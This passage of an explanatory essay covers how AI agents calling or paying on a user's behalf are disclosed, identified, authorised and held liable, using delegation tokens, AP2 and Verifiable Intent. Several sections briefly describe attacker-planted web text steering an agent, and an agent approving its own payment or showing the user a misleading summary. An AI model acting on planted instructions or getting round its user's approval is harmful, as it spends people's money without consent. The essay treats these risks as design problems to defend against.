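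The ruling concerns consent and does not require anyone to disclose that a voice is artificial. FCC rules already required callers using such a voice to identify themselves at the start of the call. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring them to disclose the use of AI as well, according to the Federal Register (2024). The proposal covers calls that a company makes, not AI systems that answer the phone. It would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to communicate, provided the call contains no advertising. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

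EPIC, a US privacy organisation, and allied consumer groups told the FCC that the disclosure was unwarranted for many calls that use generative AI, but they strongly supported it for others.

The 2024 ruling also carries less weight in court since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that FCC interpretations of the TCPA do not bind federal district courts. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that companies still need consent for AI calls. The word "artificial" is in the law itself, so a judge could reach the FCC's conclusion independently. But courts have begun to depart from the agency on other points. A federal appeals court decided in February 2026 that spoken consent is enough for telemarketing calls with an artificial voice, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written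 Consent Requirement*.

The Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC on 31 August 2026 to let political organisations call mobile phones with artificial voices without prior consent. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports the group's argument that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that campaigns would use the change to target voters deceptively. By 20 October, an FCC spokesperson was saying that the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

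American states have filled part of the gap. Since January 2025, California has required callers who use automatic dialling equipment to say when a prerecorded message has an AI voice, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. According to DLA Piper (2026), New Jersey requires anyone who uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate to say so at the start, while a separate California law applies only to people who intend to mislead. An agent that books a table for Ruth would probably fall outside all three laws.

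The European rule is broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbots and other interactive AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The provider, the company that supplies the system, must build this disclosure into its design. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, COBALT reports. Its only concession on transparency gave generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to ComplianceHub.

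The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 list voice assistants and AI agents among the systems covered, according to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The duty to disclose applies only when a system interacts directly with a person, not when one machine contacts another. If Ruth's agent rings a restaurant and a waiter answers, the agent must say that it is an AI, but Article 50 does not require this if the restaurant's own AI agent answers.

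A fraudster will ignore all these rules, so a call without a disclosure is no evidence that the caller is human. Even an honest disclosure that the caller is an AI doesn't prove whom it acts for, because any agent can say "I am an AI assistant calling for Ruth" as easily as "I am Ruth".

### Which agent, for whom, and with what permission?

A bank that gets such a call needs to know which agent is calling, whom it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. Agents make it more important to separate identity from entitlement, the last two of the five checks on a human caller described at the start. For example, Ruth may have sent the agent but allowed it only to ask for her balance.

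Checking a caller's voice does not settle any of these questions. If Ruth's agent called a bank that uses voice biometrics and spoke in a generic voice, it would fail the check even though she had sent it. If it used a clone of her voice, it might pass, but the bank still would not know that it was talking to software or whether Ruth had approved the request.

Handing the agent Ruth's password or card number is no better, because the bank can't then distinguish the agent from Ruth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a card number typed into an agent's instructions is safe only if the agent behaves reliably and resists attacks. The paper also describes a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent every record, including a video it cannot process.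 The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat that some information was not used. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have asked a person to look at the video.

Their alternative is delegation, a record which others can check that a person has allowed an agent to do specified things. It consists of three signed files, known as tokens:

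| Question | Token | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| For whom does the agent act? | User's ID token, from the service where the user signs in | Whether the user understood what they approved |
| Which agent is this? | Agent-ID token, with an identifier and possibly the agent's known limitations | Whether the agent will work as described |
| What may it do? | Delegation token, signed by the user, with limits and an expiry date | Whether a permitted action is a good idea |

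The user's token is the kind that websites already use when someone signs in through another company's account. It relies on the OpenID Foundation's OpenID Connect standard, which is built on OAuth 2.0, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). OAuth lets someone give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without giving it their airline password. South and colleagues add the agent's identity and the delegation to this system, so a website would not have to build a new one.

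### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Ruth wants two concert tickets that go on sale while she is at work. The sequence below combines the tokens from South and colleagues with features of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's published design for agent payments. Real systems may divide the work differently.

1. Ruth signs in to an identity service on her phone and registers the agent. The service can now confirm to others that the agent is hers.
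2. She tells the agent what she wants in ordinary words. Software turns this into exact rules: two tickets for this concert, from this seller, at no more than £120 in total, before midnight on Friday.
3. Her phone displays the rules. She corrects any mistake and approves them, and the phone signs them with a private key.
4. When the tickets go on sale at £55 each, the agent sends the seller its order and the signed record. It signs the order with its own private key, which matches a public key named in the record, so that nobody else can use a stolen copy of the record.
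5. The seller checks the signatures, the expiry date, whether Ruth has withdrawn permission, and whether the order fits the rules.
6. The bank makes the same checks and confirms that the payment request matches the order. It can do this because the agent's signature covers a hash of the order, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changed the price or the payee, the code would no longer match.
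7. The bank pays £110 and the agent gets a receipt, which Ruth can compare with her rules.

The record shows what Ruth authorised, but the seller and the bank have to enforce it. If neither company checks the £120 limit, her signature won't stop the agent from spending more. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction between records that support a decision and services that enforce the limits.

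Turning her words into exact rules matters because an agent may misread her instructions or follow false ones that an attacker has planted on a web page. South and colleagues regard natural-language instructions as useful but too unreliable to enforce limits by themselves. A bank's ordinary software can enforce a £120 limit even if someone has misled the agent.

Even a correct spending limit can fail if the bank checks each order against it separately. Suppose the seller's website is slow, so the agent sends a £110 order twice. If the bank compares each order with the original £120 limit, it will pay £220. To prevent this, the bank has to set aside the first £110 before it considers the second order. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money in this way and issuing a credential that works only once. It also cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use checks to AP2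 to prevent misuse of an approval through repeated or simultaneous requests.

If Ruth changes her mind, she cancels the permission at the address given in the record. This works only if the seller and the bank check that address before acting. If either checks only the signature, it will keep accepting the record until it expires, so a short expiry date is a useful safeguard.

Cancelling permission is harder when agents use other agents. Ruth's agent might ask a specialist booking agent to find the tickets. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, cryptography can ensure that permission only narrows as agents pass it on, so the booking agent could receive a limit of £120 or £60, but not £200. The review also describes VERA, a system that treats permissions as a network. If Ruth and her husband have both authorised a shared household agent and Ruth withdraws her permission,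 the agent keeps the access he granted. That is sensible for a shared agent, but Ruth may wrongly believe she has switched it off.

An agent with permission to read her bank statements and send emails could also email the statements to a stranger. Another system in the review, Bounded Agents, records the agent's actions so that it can reject a forbidden combination of permitted ones.

### What companies have built

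Most published payment schemes came out within little more than a year, and several overlap.

| Scheme | Who is behind it | What it does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, which has given it to the FIDO Alliance | Ties a user's signed approval to a particular transaction | Version 0.2 published |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | Keeps a tamper-proof log of actions a user authorised | Specification published |
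| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Lets a shop authenticate an agent | Company protocol |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Standardises how an agent checks out | Company protocol |
| FIDO Alliance agent standards | Members including Google, OpenAI, Mastercard and Visa | Common rules for delegation and agents' payments | In development |
| Agent and delegation tokens | South and colleagues | Extends existing sign-in standards to agents | Research proposal |

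Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, according to its AP2 documentation. In 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys. Google says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it wants to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Version 0.2 added "human not present" payments, in which an agent acts on instructions the user approved earlier. Google's example, reproduced in Glenbrook's *Google*, is buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

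Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 and designed it to work with AP2. PPC Land reports that it builds on work by the FIDO Alliance, the IETF, the web standards body W3C and the card-industry body EMVCo, so companies can adopt it without proprietary infrastructure.

The FIDO Alliance has set up a group on how users delegate actions to agents, chaired at its launch by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The alliance's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is starting from the Google and Mastercard designs. Until these groups finish, a shop that wants to accept every customer's agent may have to support several protocols. The shop also can't borrow rules from the identity guidelines of NIST, the US standards institute, because they were written for authenticating people. Those guidelines can help verify a customer's identity, but the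 customer's agent needs a different kind of credential.

Only the older parts, OAuth permissions and website sign-ins, are in everyday use. The delegation features that matter most to Ruth, such as a spending limit that every seller and bank enforces, are still mostly specifications. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed agent-led transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026. It doesn't give the number or value of those transactions or their error or fraud rates, so it establishes only that such payments are possible.

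### Proving that a person is behind the agent

Some services need to know only that an agent represents a real person, not which person. A ticket seller, for example, might want to stop one tout from sending a thousand agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that would let people show they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer would give each person only one, and websites could not use it to link that person's activity across sites.

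South and colleagues connect the two ideas, and South also worked on the personhood paper. A discussion forum could admit agents that carry proof of a verified human behind them and refuse other bots. A blanket ban on bots would also shut out people who rely on an agent to take part.

A personhood credential would do little to protect a bank from fraud, because fraudsters are real people and could hold one too. A bank needs to know that the agent acts for the account's owner, so it has to ask for the identity that the credential was designed to hide.

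### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

Payment law mostly assumes that a person either made a payment or didn't. Suppose Ruth's agent buys from a fake ticket site and stays within her limits. If she and her UK bank have agreed that signed limits count as consent, the payment is authorised. The UK reimbursement requirement would seldom help, because it excludes card payments. If the agent paid by bank transfer, Ruth and the bank could disagree about whether she counts as a victim when the site deceived her software rather than her.

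If the agent instead spent £500, the result would depend on what the bank had agreed to check. If Ruth had signed a limit of £120, she would not have consented to the payment, so the bank would normally have to refund it as unauthorised. If she had simply given the agent her card number, the bank would have seen a correct number and no limit, and it could argue that she had authorised whatever the agent bought or had been grossly negligent in handing over the number.

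American law is less favourable to Ruth. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives someone else the means to use her account is generally liable for the transfers that person makes, even ones beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule dates from a time when that would have been a relative or colleague, and it refers to a "person", so a court would have to decide whether it also covers software or the company that runs it. For credit cards, her liability would depend on whether the agent had "apparent authority", meaning that it reasonably looked as though she had authorised it.

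AP2's approvals and receipts and Verifiable Intent's log are evidence for a dispute. They could show that the agent ignored a limit or that the bank overlooked a cancellation, but they do not determine who pays. A duty to refund has to come from a law or a contract, such as the rules that card networks impose on banks and shops. The UK splits the cost of refunds between the sending and receiving payment firms, but not the company that supplies the agent. Ruth could claim from that company only under its own terms or general consumer law.

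### A signature shows origin, not honesty

The New Hampshire robocalls carried valid signatures even though the caller had no right to use the number. A signed delegation has the same weakness. It can show that Ruth's phone approved a £5,000 payment to a new adviser, but not that the adviser is genuine or that nobody was coaching her. A bank that relaxed its other checks because the record was valid would repeat the mistake of trusting an A-level attestation without checking who gave it.

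The telephone system offers less protection, though. A telephone company signs a call before anyone speaks, so its signature can't cover the request. Ruth's signature can cover the amount, the payee and the date. A fraudster who deceives her agent is therefore limited to what she approved, whereas one who deceives her on the telephone can keep asking for more.

More complete records raise a privacy problem, because the identity service may be able to see every shop Ruth's agent visits. A seller who reads in the record that her limit is £120 also has a reason to charge £120 for tickets that cost £110. South and colleagues suggest a type of credential, standardised by W3C, that lets the holder reveal only the facts needed for one transaction. They acknowledge that cancellation and similar functions are better tested in existing sign-in systems, and expect many services to combine the two. A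 simpler protection for Ruth would be to let the bank check the limit and tell the seller only that the payment is approved.

### A scheme is as strong as its least careful issuer

A small group of telephone carriers seems to handle most illegal calls, and their signatures are as valid as any other carrier's. AI agents will also have issuers, companies that confirm who a user is and register the agent. South and colleagues suggest that a company could register an agent automatically when creating it for a customer, with an email account as the link to that customer. This is convenient, but anyone can open an email account under another person's name. If shops treat all issuers alike, fraudsters will choose the one with the weakest identity checks.

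Accepting only careful issuers also has a drawback. If shops trust agents from only four or five large companies, a customer who dislikes all of them, or who runs a free model on a laptop, can't use an agent to buy anything. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the donation also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field. An open specification reduces the risk of lock-in but doesn't remove it, because the companies that write the standard can also decide whose agents meet it. Publishing the conditions for becoming an issuer, and removing issuers only for proven failures, would help. The US telephone industry has been reluctant to remove anyone except for unpaid fees or missing paperwork, which shows that such conditions also need enforcing.

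Ruth's bank already knows her, so it could register her agents in its own app and would not need to rely on a third party when one of them asks it to pay. By contrast, someone who answers a phone call depends on a company chosen by the caller for evidence of who is calling. Shops and other services that have never dealt with Ruth would still need outside issuers.

### Approval belongs in a channel the requester does not control

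At Fideuram, the message, the call and the confirming emails all came from the fraudsters. An agent could give the same false impression of independent confirmation without meaning to deceive. If it operates the computer where Ruth gives her approval, it can press the approval button itself or show her a summary that differs from what she is signing. The approval should therefore appear on a device or in an app that the agent cannot operate, and the bank's software should write the text she reads. One task of the FIDO Alliance group is to set clear boundaries between actions that users start and those that agents start.

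South and colleagues warn that people asked for approval too often develop "prompt fatigue" and approve requests without reading them, much as some people give in to repeated sign-in requests. They recommend fixed rules for routine actions and asking the user only about unusual or risky ones. Under this approach, the small ticket purchase would need no second approval, but a first payment to an unknown account would.

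This principle can exclude the people who gain most from agents. Someone who delegates because they cannot see or operate a phone screen may be unable to check a summary on it. They could instead approve by another method they can use, or name a trusted person to approve large payments, as Monzo customers already can. Either option would keep the second channel without requiring a particular device.

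A father who hears what sounds like his daughter crying on the phone may send money without calling her back to check. If his AI agent receives an urgent message in her voice instead, the bank can hold the payment until he approves it, however urgent the message is. The hold gives him a chance to call her first. But if the agent passes on the story and he believes it, he may approve the payment without checking, just as he might have if he had taken the call himself.

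### Whoever can prevent a loss should bear some of it

The UK's refund rule probably reduced the fraud it covers, and the firms that stood to pay the most in refunds appear to have improved most. The same reasoning would divide an agent's losses according to who could have prevented them. The bank should pay if it ignored a spending limit or a cancellation, and the shop should pay if it accepted an order outside the record. If planted text on a web page tricked the agent into buying the wrong thing, the agent's supplier was better placed than Ruth to prevent that. Ruth should bear some of the loss if she gave an agent unlimited access after a clear warning, but holding her to every line of a long permission screen would put the loss on the person least able to reduce it.

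This division is more practical with signed records than after a telephone call. A bank seldom has a recording of the call that deceived its customer, but a signed log could show what Ruth approved, what the agent requested and which company failed to check. The amounts would also be easier to foresee, because a supplier could cap its agents' payments at a sum it could afford to refund.

Small suppliers would still struggle with full liability. One refund of £85,000, the current UK cap, could bankrupt a start-up that earns a few pounds a month from each customer, and a shop with one employee can't write software to check every scheme's records. Small firms would probably rent these functions from the card networks and large technology companies, which would worsen the lock-in problem. A lower cap for small suppliers, or compulsory insurance, would reduce these effects but leave customers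 with weaker protection or higher charges.

The company that supplies an agent has much more control over losses than a telephone company has over losses from a cloned voice, because it chooses and tests the model and can restrict what the agent does. But if Ruth runs free software on her own laptop, there may be no supplier to charge for a loss. The bank would then be the only business able to enforce her limit, and it could reasonably insist on a low one.
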